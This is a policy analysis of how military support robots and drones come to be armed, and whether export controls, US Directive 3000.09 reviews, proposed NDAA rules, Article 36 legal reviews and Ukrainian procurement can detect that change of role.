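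The INF Treaty's rule about types would avoid some of this uncertainty. If it applied to ground robots, the live-fire trials of one THeMIS with a grenade launcher in 2025 would have made every THeMIS count as a weapon carrier. A photograph of the trials would be enough evidence, without any inspection of the software. But the rule would also cover the German-funded robots that carry supplies and the versions built to evacuate the wounded. A government that wanted to supply only unarmed robots would have to choose a model that nobody had ever armed, and even those robots would count as weapon carriers if a workshop near the front later armed one.

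## Can export controls separate support systems from weapons?

A government can restrict its companies' exports without persuading its rivals to sign a treaty. Export controls also cover individual vehicles, parts and software, so they can apply to a supply robot before anyone puts a gun on it. Their weakness is that officials decide when the goods leave the country, but soldiers may arm those goods years later.

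Officials can judge an item by its capability, such as its range and payload, by what its maker designed it for, or by who will use it and for what. Most countries combine these tests, which differ in how they treat a support system that soldiers later arm.

### 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres

The best-known capability test comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a voluntary arrangement that seven countries announced in 1987 and that now has 35 members. Its members want to slow the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons by limiting trade in the missiles and drones that could deliver them. They agree on a common list of items to control, and each applies it through its own laws.

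The list, MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), has two categories. Category I includes any complete drone that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, and it explicitly covers reconnaissance and target drones as well as cruise missiles. Members are supposed to start from "a strong presumption to deny" such exports. Category II includes other drones that can fly at least 300 km, whatever they carry, and members have more freedom to sell them.

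Payload means everything on board that the aircraft can fly without, so cameras count by weight just as bombs do. Range means the one-way distance on full tanks at the most efficient speed and height, even if the radio link wouldn't reach that far. A drone that can take 500 kg of food to a base 150 km away and bring a full load back is therefore a Category I system, even if it only ever carries food.

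Governments also have to consider whether an owner could carry more cargo by carrying less fuel. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone can lift 700 kg of fuel and cargo together and burns half a kilogram of fuel per kilometre. It belongs in Category I because it can carry 500 kg of cargo with 200 kg of fuel, enough for 400 km, even if its maker's advertised figures of 300 kg over 800 km suggest Category II. If it could lift only 600 kg in total, it would fly 200 km with 500 kg of cargo and would be in Category II.

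An FPV drone that carries a few kilograms of explosive for 20 km is below both thresholds. *Deemed Exports FAQs*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that controls dual-use exports, confirms that such drones are not MTCR-controlled. Russia's Geran-2 flies well over 1,000 km, but its warhead is far lighter than 500 kg, so it falls in Category II. The MTCR thus restricts a large cargo drone more tightly than either of these weapons. This makes little sense as a safeguard against mission creep because the founders were thinking of nuclear warheads, and they expected a simple one to weigh roughly 500 kg.

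A capability test prevents a seller from escaping control by calling an aircraft a cargo carrier or a camera platform. The Global Hawk is a Category I drone, though the US Air Force has never fielded it with weapons. The original Predator, with its sensors and two Hellfires, carried only about 300 kg and would fall in Category II. But because the test treats all payloads alike, arming a drone doesn't change its classification. A Category I cargo drone stays in Category I when its owner adds bombs, and a small camera drone stays outside the regime when its owner adds a grenade.

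The United States applies missile controls to drones with spraying systems that hold more than 20 litres, because they could spread chemical or biological agents. The crop-spraying drones that soldiers convert in Ukraine hold 30 or 40 litres, but replacing the tank with bombs removes the feature that made them subject to these controls.

### What the maker designed

In the United States, the State Department controls exports of weapons and other defence articles on the US Munitions List, while the Commerce Department controls dual-use items and some less sensitive military ones. National Law Review's *U.S. Department of State Eases Military Drone Export Review Policy* (2025) cites a Munitions List entry for drones "specially designed to incorporate a defense article", which would include a drone built to carry missiles. Commerce has one code for non-military drones, 9A012, and a stricter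 one, 9A610, for military drones that are not on the Munitions List.

Ground robots fall under the US export rules for vehicles. The State Department explained in the Federal Register that how a vehicle moves or takes orders is irrelevant, even if the public calls it a robot. According to a note in US federal regulations (eCFR), a gun integrated into a vehicle is controlled in the vehicle's category. An American company that exported a robot with a built-in machine gun would therefore be exporting an armed vehicle. If the company exported an unarmed robot and the buyer got the gun from another company, as with the THeMIS and the Buria, it would have exported only an unarmed vehicle.

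The phrase "specially designed" is much broader in some rules than in others. In the MTCR annex, a part is specially designed for a missile only if it has "no other function or use". The Commerce Department set a much broader standard in August 2026. According to the law firm WSGR, companies should review a drone as possibly military if someone has adapted it for a military customer "by adding at least one feature or capability" that civilian versions lack, "regardless of significance". The department also said it would probably treat certain drones capable of military reconnaissance or combat support as military.

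This could bring a support drone under military controls before it has any weapon, but the test applies only to what the manufacturer did. DJI designed the Mavic for photographers, and a soldier's 3D-printed grenade release doesn't change that. A company might also keep a drone in the civilian category by selling it with the same feature to firefighters.

### What the buyer promises

Under the MTCR's guidelines, a government should sell an item that could help to deliver nuclear, biological or chemical weapons only if the buyer's government promises to use it for its stated purpose and not to modify, copy or pass it on without consent (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*, 2025). American policy is more specific about drones. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (Ford, 2020), a paper by the State Department official then in charge of nonproliferation,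 describes a condition that the recipient of an unarmed drone must not put any weapon on it, American or foreign, without express US permission.

This condition directly addresses the step from support to strike, and something like it seems to have worked for large drones. Italy flew its Reapers unarmed for years until Washington approved a sale of weapons for them. Italy was an ally with a handful of very conspicuous aircraft, so a broken promise would have been hard to hide, and it would have put at risk the American missiles, spare parts and training that Italy needed. But a promise not to *arm* a drone may not cover every strike function. France's Reapers guided bombs and missiles from other aircraft while still unarmed.

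Blocking exports of a component may not stop a weapon from being made if the buyer has alternatives. In April 2021 the Canadian government cancelled export permits for camera turrets that Turkey was fitting to its Bayraktar TB2 drones. It had found that Azerbaijan used the cameras in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, contrary to assurances from Turkey. The turrets found targets and marked them with a laser, but contained no explosives. The drone's maker switched to a Turkish camera and kept exporting the drone.

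Inspections are supposed to show whether buyers keep their promises. The State and Commerce Departments both check how foreign buyers use American drones, and some military models require extra security and record-keeping. But even counting weapons is hard in wartime. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion worth of the equipment in Ukraine that required the closest monitoring, which was 59 percent of the total value of such equipment. An overdue inventory doesn't mean that equipment was stolen. But if inspectors can't reach the front to count missiles, they are also unlikely to find out whether a brigade has mounted weapons on a robot.

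| System | Capability test (MTCR) | Design test | End-use test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo drone that can carry 500 kg over 300 km | Category I | Civilian or military, depending on its features | Depends on the buyer and its promises |
| The same drone after its owner adds bombs | Still Category I | The exported product has not changed | Breaks a promise not to arm it, if there was one |
| Camera drone after a soldier adds a grenade | Not covered | Still a civilian design | Covered only if the seller knew, or the buyer had promised |
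| FPV drone built as a weapon | Not covered | Military | Its use is clear from the start |
| Cargo robot after a brigade adds a machine gun | Not covered, because it doesn't fly | The exported product has not changed | Breaks a promise not to arm it, if there was one |

### The United States reinterprets the MTCR

American officials came to think the 500 kg rule was costing the United States sales without stopping the spread of drones. In March 2018 they proposed that MTCR members treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h, except for cruise missiles, as Category II. The regime decides by consensus, and after two years of meetings some members still disagreed. On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration adopted the change on its own.

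Ford defended this as consistent with the guidelines, because good reasons can overcome a presumption. Kimball (2020), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, named the Reaper and the Global Hawk among the drones that would benefit. Of the two, only the Reaper has been fielded with missiles, so the speed limit was no better than the original test at separating support from strike. The limit was meant to identify aircraft that would be poor at delivering a nuclear weapon.

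President Biden kept the exception and went further in a memorandum of 3 January 2025. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025), officials would have more flexibility to approve exports of certain Category I missiles, drones and space rockets to partners with strong export controls. They still could not approve the transfer of a complete factory for making them. Breaking Defense (2025) noted that Washington had traditionally discouraged even friendly MTCR members from building their own Category I systems.

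On 15 September 2025, during President Trump's second administration, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. It would assess each sale under the ordinary policy on conventional arms, which considers human rights and the risk of misuse, without the Missile Technology Control Regime's presumption of refusal. Stone and Catchpole (2025), in *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, reported for Reuters that the change cleared the way for a Saudi request for more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

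Comparing large drones to fighters can help guard against mission creep, because officials who approve a fighter know it will carry weapons and can hardly claim later that they didn't. But the comparison helps only if they apply it to unarmed drones too, and ask how a buyer might use a surveillance aircraft after arming it. According to the National Law Review article, it was also unclear how the new policy would affect loitering munitions, which circle over an area before crashing into a target.

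The main argument for these changes is that a buyer who is refused can get a drone elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that China and the United Arab Emirates, neither of which is an MTCR member, export Category I drones, though an Emirati official told the Service in 2018 that the country made and exported none. Ford argued that when members refuse to sell, the market goes to the suppliers who care least about proliferation. If so, an American sale is better for controlling mission creep, because it comes with a condition against arming the drone without permission. CSIS's *Revising Missile Controls Is Necessary to Help Allies* adds that looser rules would strengthen allies and help prevent nuclear proliferation.

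Critics worry most about precedent. Van Diepen, a former senior US nonproliferation official, warned in *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* that other governments could claim the same discretion and supply America's adversaries, and that Washington would then find it harder to object. Rachel Stohl of the Stimson Center, quoted by Kimball, doubted that the 2020 change would even win many sales, because buyers increasingly wanted smaller drones that Category I had never covered.

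Stohl was largely right about the market. The TB2, which made Turkey a major drone exporter, carries about 150 kg, so the 500 kg rule never blocked exports of a comparable American drone. Turkey is also a member of the MTCR. The competition argument is stronger for the biggest drones, since Saudi Arabia agreed in 2023 to buy the Akıncı, a much larger Turkish model. The MTCR was not the only obstacle to American sales, however. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Reuters report that Washington had withheld large drones from Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture the technology.

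### The American drone rules of 2026

While the State Department was changing its approach to military drones, Commerce relaxed its rules for commercial ones in two steps. The first rule (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 20 January and removed the licence requirement for exporting commercial drones with a flight time under an hour to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates controls on conventional arms and dual-use items.

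The January rule also let companies send long-range cargo and crop-spraying drones to a smaller group of allies and partners without an individual licence, unless the drone could deliver 500 kg over 300 km. Fenwick's *BIS Eases Export Control Requirements for Certain Commercial Drones* (2026) explains that the exporter still has to tell the buyer how the drone is classified, get a signed statement from the buyer and keep records. The department expected the rule to eliminate only 30 licence applications a year, which means few companies had been applying to export such drones.

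The second rule went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) raised the threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours of flight, effective 13 August. It also dropped an older test of whether a drone could fly in strong wind. Companies can now export most commercial drones below the three-hour limit to most countries without a licence. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls* (2026) notes that President Trump announced tariffs of up to 100 percent on imported drones and parts the same day, and that both measures were meant to help American manufacturers.

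Drones that can fly at least 300 km remain under missile controls. Commerce also kept stricter controls on short-endurance drones with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors. Its reason, quoted by the law firm Steptoe, was that adversaries might buy cheap drones to get at their "easily-removable payloads". The department understood that a payload can be separated from its drone, but the rule does little about buyers adding a weapon to one.

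The remaining end-use checks depend mostly on the buyer's country. According to WSGR, a seller dealing with China, Burma, Cambodia, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela must make sure that no military user is involved, and exports to Russia, Belarus, Iran and a few other places still need a licence. The rule also added some small drones to the control list, which slightly tightened controls for those buyers. For most other countries there is no such check. If a police force in one of them bought a commercial drone with a two-hour endurance to watch a border and then hung grenades from it, it would not be breaking a licence condition, because the seller never needed a licence.

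### European and Chinese controls

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation includes a catch-all control, which can apply to items not on any control list. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities say an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a purpose must tell the authorities.

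The military catch-all in the EU's dual-use regulation could cover an ordinary motor on its way to a factory that makes attack drones. It applies less clearly to finished drones, because the regulation defines military end use mainly as building an item into military equipment, or using it to make or maintain such equipment. A soldier who uses a camera drone to direct artillery has not clearly done either. EU sanctions on Russia largely avoid this problem by banning exports of drones and many parts whatever their purpose. The catch-all doesn't apply to Ukraine, which is under no arms embargo, so it would not stop a Ukrainian brigade from arming a European cargo drone.

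China's controls matter more for small drones, since Chinese companies make most of the world's consumer models and many of the parts that other manufacturers use. In September 2023 the government began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, lasers, thermal cameras and radios, and temporarily for some consumer drones. A year later it ended the temporary controls but kept a ban on exporting any civilian drone, whether or not it is on the control list, if the exporter knows or should know that the buyer wants it for military purposes.

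China's rule is one of the strictest anywhere on paper, since it covers a Mavic bought for scouting as well as one bought for bombing. But both armies in Ukraine have flown Chinese drones in very large numbers. In May 2025 President Zelensky said that China had stopped selling Mavics to Ukraine and other European countries while still selling them to Russia, which Beijing denied. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a drone reached the front because an official knowingly let it through or because a shopkeeper in a third country resold it.

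On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (October 2026), in "Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry", reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt. ChinaTalk (October 2026), in "MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI", reported that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The rules seem unlikely to have much effect on the small vision models on attack drones, because developers can start from published models.

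### What investigators found in the wreckage

The best evidence on enforcement comes from weapons recovered in Ukraine. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research, a British group that traces weapons in war zones, took apart Iranian drones that Russia had used there. US-based companies had made 82 percent of the components it documented, although Iran had been under US sanctions for decades. The same year, RUSI researchers examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component. At least 80 of these were under US export controls, so most were ordinary electronics that a distributor could have sold to almost anyone.

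More recent finds include the Jetson Orin, the small Nvidia computer that turned up in the V2U and in the drone that exploded at the Zaporizhzhia gas station. This general-purpose module also suits warehouse robots. American rules forbid selling it to Russia, but Nvidia sells such modules through distributors around the world. A module may be resold several times, and the last buyer may not tell the seller that it is going to Russia.

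Even large parts can get past export controls. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Chinese companies had shipped engines to the Russian maker of the Garpiya, a long-range attack drone, after Western governments had sanctioned the engine's manufacturer. The shippers described the engines as industrial refrigeration units. The drone maker planned to build more than 6,000 Garpiyas that year, up from 2,000 in 2024. China's foreign ministry said it strictly controls dual-use exports.

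These cases show that diversion happens, but they are a poor guide to how often controls succeed, because investigators can examine only the parts that got through, not the shipments that customs officers stopped. Trade figures are less one-sided. The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of goods important on the battlefield were only about 10 percent lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the full-scale invasion. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that Chinese exporters had raised their prices for controlled goods far more for Russian buyers than for others. So the controls have probably made Russian weapons more expensive and slower to build, without stopping Russia from building many of them.

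Export controls on Russia did even less to separate support systems from weapons. They mostly aimed to keep parts out of Russia altogether, whether for a supply robot or a bomb. That is reasonable during a war, but we can learn little from it about whether controls could stop a friendly army from arming the support systems it buys.

### Local assembly and software

Export controls on complete drones have little effect on an army that builds its own. Ukrainian workshops assemble FPV drones from motors, frames, cameras, radios and flight controllers, many of them made in China. No finished drone crosses a border, so customs officers cannot check what it can carry or what its maker designed it for.

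Controlling drone parts is difficult because the quantities are small compared with civilian trade. A million FPV drones need four million motors. If each motor weighs about 60 grams, the total is 240 tonnes, or roughly a dozen shipping containers. Racing drones and camera drones use the same motors, so an inspector who opened a container would find nothing unusual. Engines for long-range drones, good thermal cameras and precise navigation sensors have fewer makers and buyers, so controls on them are more likely to work.

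Software is even harder to control. MTCR controls don't apply to software in the public domain. ArduPilot, which Ukraine used in Operation Spiderweb, is public, so anyone can download it without government permission. The August 2026 rule also lifted American national security controls on software for drones that fly for less than three hours.

Software updates create a problem even where an exporter did need a licence. Under the MTCR annex, permission to export a drone also covers later bug fixes, provided that they don't improve what the drone can do. An update that enabled a cargo drone to recognise tanks would therefore not be covered. But the exporter decides whether to call an update a bug fix, and can send the file without any customs officer seeing it.

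The buyer may not need the exporter's help to turn a support system into a weapon. Ukraine, for example, already trains its own recognition models. If a brigade loaded one onto an imported supply drone, it might break a promise to the seller. But the brigade would have exported nothing, so no licensing office would have a reason to examine the change.

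## Can procurement and weapons-review rules catch the change?

An export office usually doesn't know what happens to a robot after it crosses the border, but the army that buys the robot keeps it and decides how to use it. The army's procurement rules and weapons reviews might therefore catch a support system as it becomes a weapon. Procurement rules require officials to approve a system before the army develops, buys or fields it. Weapons reviews require lawyers to check whether the army could use it lawfully. These approvals and reviews usually happen at fixed points in a programme, and soldiers may add a gun between those points.

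The most detailed public example is Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons. Applying it to one robot is the easiest way to see how it affects mission creep.

### One cargo robot, step by step

Suppose a US Army unit has a tracked robot that carries ammunition and drives itself. The Department of Defense directive doesn't apply to it, because paragraph 1.1.b excludes unarmed platforms. This would be true even if the robot had excellent software for recognising people and vehicles.

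The unit then mounts a machine gun that a soldier aims and fires by remote control. The directive now applies, so the Army has to test the robot in realistic conditions, train its operators and get a legal review. But the robot can skip *senior review*, the stage at which top officials must approve a system themselves, because paragraph 1.2.d(1) exempts weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected. The Army only has to document why the exemption applies.

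Next, attack drones begin targeting the robot, and the unit wants software that can shoot them down faster than a soldier could. The robot would then choose and engage targets by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon system. Paragraph 1.2.d(3) could still exempt it from senior review, because it covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. To qualify, the system must let an operator stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage.

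The exemption makes sense for shooting at small drones, which have nobody in them, but its limits are vague. Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and gets an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near an enemy tank formation, it could fight the tanks without anyone senior having approved the weapon, because tanks count as equipment even though they usually have people inside.

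Finally, the unit wants the robot to guard a crossroads and fire at any enemy soldier who approaches, without waiting for an operator. No exemption covers this use. Under paragraph 1.2.c, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. It needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

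The officials examine the design at the first approval. They check, for example, that attacks will stay within the time and area the commander intended, and that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. At the second approval, they examine test results, training and the finished legal review, and check whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it behaves in unintended ways.

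| What the unit does with the robot | Paragraph | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets it carry ammunition and drive itself | 1.1.b(2) | No | No |
| Loads it with mines, drives it into a bunker and detonates them | 1.1.b(4), probably | Probably not | No |
| Adds a gun that a soldier aims and fires | 1.2.d(1) | Yes | No |
| Lets software shoot down attacking drones while an operator supervises | 1.2.d(3) | Yes | No |
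| Lets software choose enemy soldiers and fire at them | 1.2.c | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Takes the gun off again | 1.1.b(2) | No | No |

The second row is in doubt because the directive excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand. A robot that a person steers on a one-way trip seems to fit that description, and so does an FPV drone without terminal guidance.

On a plain reading, the directive excludes both a surveillance drone with a laser designator, because it is an unarmed platform, and the laser-guided bomb, because it is a manually guided munition. A drone like the early Predator or the French Reaper could therefore take on its first role in strikes without coming under the directive.

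Because of these gaps, the directive does not require a decision by senior officials when a support robot first gets a weapon. The gaps are understandable in a policy about autonomy, and the text from the CCW talks has similar ones.

### When a modification needs a new review

As written, the rules on modification are fairly strict. If engineers turn an ordinary weapon into an autonomous one, it needs senior review even if the Army has used the original for years. An approved autonomous weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. For example, if officials had approved the crossroads robot for shooting at vehicles in open country, the Army would need new approval to use it against people in a town, even if the hardware were identical.

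The directive also requires the commanders who run US operations to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in ways that fall outside the exemptions. The Altius drones, for example, are semi-autonomous partly because of standing procedures, according to Just Security. A commander would need approval before changing those procedures to let the drones select targets.

The directive's wording guards against gradual change because the comparison is with the version that officials approved, not the most recent one, so a series of small changes can add up to a substantial one. But a weapon that was exempt from the start has no approved version to compare it with. Somebody also has to notice the change and ask about it. The directive created a working group that can advise whether a system needs senior review when a military department, the special operations command or a defence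 agency requests it.

Experiments are another gap. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the policy in 2023, told reporters that it does not cover science and technology work, which includes laboratory research and field experiments. The directive's definition of fielding also excludes tests and exercises. In wartime it can be hard to separate an experiment from an operation. The reported Ukrainian trial of autonomous drones near Bakhmut was both a test of new software and an attack on Russian soldiers.

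The deputy secretary of defense can waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver covers only that review, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality seem to remain. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver.

Congress has used the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law, to learn more about how the Pentagon uses these powers. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) lists three recent requirements. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and until 2029 it must report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Since the 2026 law, it must also notify the committees within 30 days of a waiver, identifying the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified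 annex. These requirements don't let a committee block a waiver, and the reports wouldn't cover a cargo robot with a remotely fired gun.

### What the Pentagon has reviewed

Very little is public about actual reviews. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed senior review, although the process had existed since the first version of the directive in 2012. Breaking Defense suggested that either no programme had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or any that did had received a waiver. It also noted that the most advanced programmes were still experimental, which would have kept them outside the process.

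The Pentagon has refused to discuss particular weapons since the 2023 revision, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. A senior official said in August 2023 that the department had started the review process but that the details were classified. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon that selects its own targets, and of no official statement denying it. It says Project Whiplash, an effort to build autonomous armed jet skis, might eventually produce such a weapon.

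Outsiders can't tell whether senior review has ever stopped or changed a weapon. The review may have influenced designs without a formal case, because programme managers can avoid it by keeping an operator in charge of target selection. Horowitz said that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the 2023 version made approval easier, because it told managers what they had to do.

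### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* says the memorandum ordered faster adoption of AI and reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements.

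The deadline was 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision of the 2023 text. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still treated the 2023 reviews as current on 23 September. An unpublished revision could exist, since the law requires only a briefing to the committees.

Supporters of a faster process point to Ukraine, where armies adapt drones and software within days. Wood and Hamilton explain that machine learning is especially hard to review at this pace. A model works better if engineers retrain it on recent data from the front, but testing the new version can take longer than building the next one. In that case, reviewers approve software that is already out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued more bluntly in a January strategy memo, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough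 outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

In response to NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, warned Hegseth that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians in countries that host American bases (Gallego, 2026). After such an incident, a host government might restrict the use of its bases or airspace. An enemy that understood this might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. Gallego also asked about targeting recommendations from AI decision-support software, which the 2023 directive mostly doesn't cover because it isn't a weapon system.

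The case for speeding up testing is stronger than the case for speeding up senior review. Wood and Hamilton think time pressure is greatest on the 3000.09 process, but there is no public example of the process delaying a weapon, and it had no cases in its first six years. Shortening it may therefore save less time than supporters hope. Removing it could matter more if AI suppliers also accept contracts for "any lawful use", because the Pentagon's own reviews would then be one of the few remaining checks.

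### What the Senate proposed

A president can easily change a directive, so some senators want to put the reviews into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added a framework for doing this to its draft of the 2027 NDAA. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would codify the existing review process and urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. Weapons would have to record how they selected targets and let operators intervene. The Pentagon would also have to collect data on failures and near misses.

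Those records could be very useful for spotting mission creep. If a robot's log recorded that software had begun selecting targets a gunner used to select, an investigator would not have to reconstruct the change from wreckage.

The committee text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. Under the bill, an approval would last three years, after which the weapon would need another review. Some weapons exempt under the directive would also have to go through the new process. Regular expiry would help catch gradual changes, because reviewers would examine the weapon in its current form even if nobody had reported a change.

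The bill would do less about the cargo robot, because it keeps the exclusion for unarmed platforms and the exemption for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Someone could still mount the cannon on Kallenborn's robot dog. The bill would also give the main decision to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, whereas the directive requires three. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would only be consulted, and only before fielding.

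On the other hand, the bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons, so it could apply to targeting software like Maven. But a separate clause excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and it isn't clear which provision would take precedence. Testing could also be a problem, because the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check all these systems, and the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

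The committee voted 18 to 9 to send its bill to the Senate floor, according to MeriTalk. The House had passed its own version by late July (Ioanes, 2026, *House-passed defense bill includes controversial US-Israel tech measure*). Both chambers have to agree on one text before the president can sign it. In early December there was no public compromise text, so negotiators could still rewrite or drop the Senate's framework.

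### One command for uncrewed systems

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. The command is meant to fix an acquisition system that can't keep up with technology, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*. It should begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

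A new combatant command needs legislation, and the Senate committee's bill would create such a command for autonomous systems, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. But the memo that Vincent obtained says that, without new legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command's planners want "service-like" powers, including some over acquisition. If they get those powers, the organisation that buys uncrewed systems may also strongly influence how the armed forces use them.

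Putting a single command in charge of robots could help to catch role changes, because it could keep one record for each robot throughout its life. At present one office may buy a supply robot, another the gun and a third the recognition software, and none of them has to consider the combination. But a single command could also make conversion much easier, because the people who want an armed robot would no longer have to persuade a separate owner. Air Combat Command, for example, was able to remove the Predator's laser designators because it owned the aircraft.

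The new command's approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" uncrewed systems that deliver combat power. Officials with that mission will probably be judged on how many systems they field, so it would be safer for someone else to do the reviews.

Approvals for defensive weapons may speed up first. In November Hegseth reissued guidance meant to shorten the approval process for weapons that destroy drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). A gun that protects a supply robot from FPV drones is one of these weapons, and it may already be exempt from senior review. A support robot that needs protection could therefore be armed with very little scrutiny.

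### What triggers an Article 36 review

Legal reviews depend less on whether a system is autonomous, so they can apply when a robot gets an ordinary gun. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a "new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but Wood and Hamilton note that it has reviewed weapons as a matter of policy since 1974. Directive 3000.09 extends these reviews to modifications of semi-autonomous weapons.

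The treaty doesn't define "new". The ICRC's 2006 guide to these reviews counts a weapon as new if a state is acquiring it for the first time, even if other armies have used it for decades. It also recommends a review when a modification alters a weapon's function. The guide isn't binding, and states have their own thresholds for when a review is needed.

On this reading, a new payload can trigger a review. A cargo robot is an ordinary vehicle until an army decides to put a gun on it, when the combination becomes a new weapon for that army. But if the army's lawyers have already approved the same gun and remote mount on another vehicle, they may reasonably decide there is little left to examine.

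A software update is harder to classify. Fixing a fault in the robot's steering shouldn't count as a change of function. An update that lets the robot choose its targets clearly does, and one that adds people to a list of vehicles probably does too. Retraining falls in between. Wood and Hamilton point out that even small changes to a model's training data can shift its behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, so the size of an update is a poor guide to its importance.

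A change in use can count even without a technical change, because the article covers *methods* of warfare. If an army began routinely using its supply robots to deliver explosives, that could be a new method even though the vehicles were the same. A surveillance drone that starts marking targets with a laser might also qualify as a new means of warfare. However, states are much more likely to notice a purchase than a change in how their forces use equipment.

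Even a careful legal review would rarely stop an army from arming a support robot, because machine guns and remotely driven vehicles are both lawful. The lawyers would have grounds to object if a brigade added a gun to an evacuation robot and left the red cross on it, or if the software could not tell soldiers from civilians in the places where the army meant to use it. Article 36 does not require them to consider whether the donor agreed to the robot being armed, or whether the army needed it more for carrying water.

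Many states may not do these reviews at all. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but in published counts, usually only about 20 have a regular review procedure. The true number could be higher, since the treaty does not require states to publish their reviews or even to say that they hold them. This makes it hard to know how often a new payload or software update has led to a second review.

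### How Ukraine approves its robots

Ukraine has joined the protocol, so Article 36 applies to its robots too, but the government has said little publicly about how it does legal reviews in this war. Its procurement system is easier to follow. The defence ministry approves models for use, and units can order many of them through the online marketplace.

The advantage of this system is that manufacturers learn quickly from experience at the front. A unit that gets a bad robot can choose a different one next time, whereas an American unit might wait years for a replacement. The disadvantage is that soldiers do some of the testing themselves, as the 3rd Assault Brigade did in its live-fire test of armed robots.

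Approval of a model also gives little indication of how it will later be used. If the ministry has approved both a carrier and a gun module, one brigade can mount the module on the carrier and the next can remove it. Neither change requires a new purchase, so a check at purchase would miss both.

Ukraine has reportedly banned AI control of the final stage of attacks on people. A ban on one function can apply to every robot and every update without anyone reviewing each one. It also takes far fewer resources than a review, although it still depends on units obeying it.

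### A fresh review at each change of role

The obvious remedy is to require a new review whenever a system changes role, but this would be unworkable in a war if each robot needed its own review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a brigade has 40 robots and changes each one's role once a week. It would need 2,080 reviews a year, and if each took one person a working day, that would require about nine full-time reviewers. In the most dangerous sectors, the enemy would destroy some robots before their reviews were finished.

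Reviewing configurations would take much less work. Suppose the robots can carry cargo, a machine gun, a grenade launcher or an explosive charge. Each of the three weapons can work in three ways: a person controls it directly, software tracks a target that a person chose, or software chooses the target. With the cargo version, that makes ten configurations to review. Soldiers could then switch between approved configurations as often as they liked, as long as they recorded each change.

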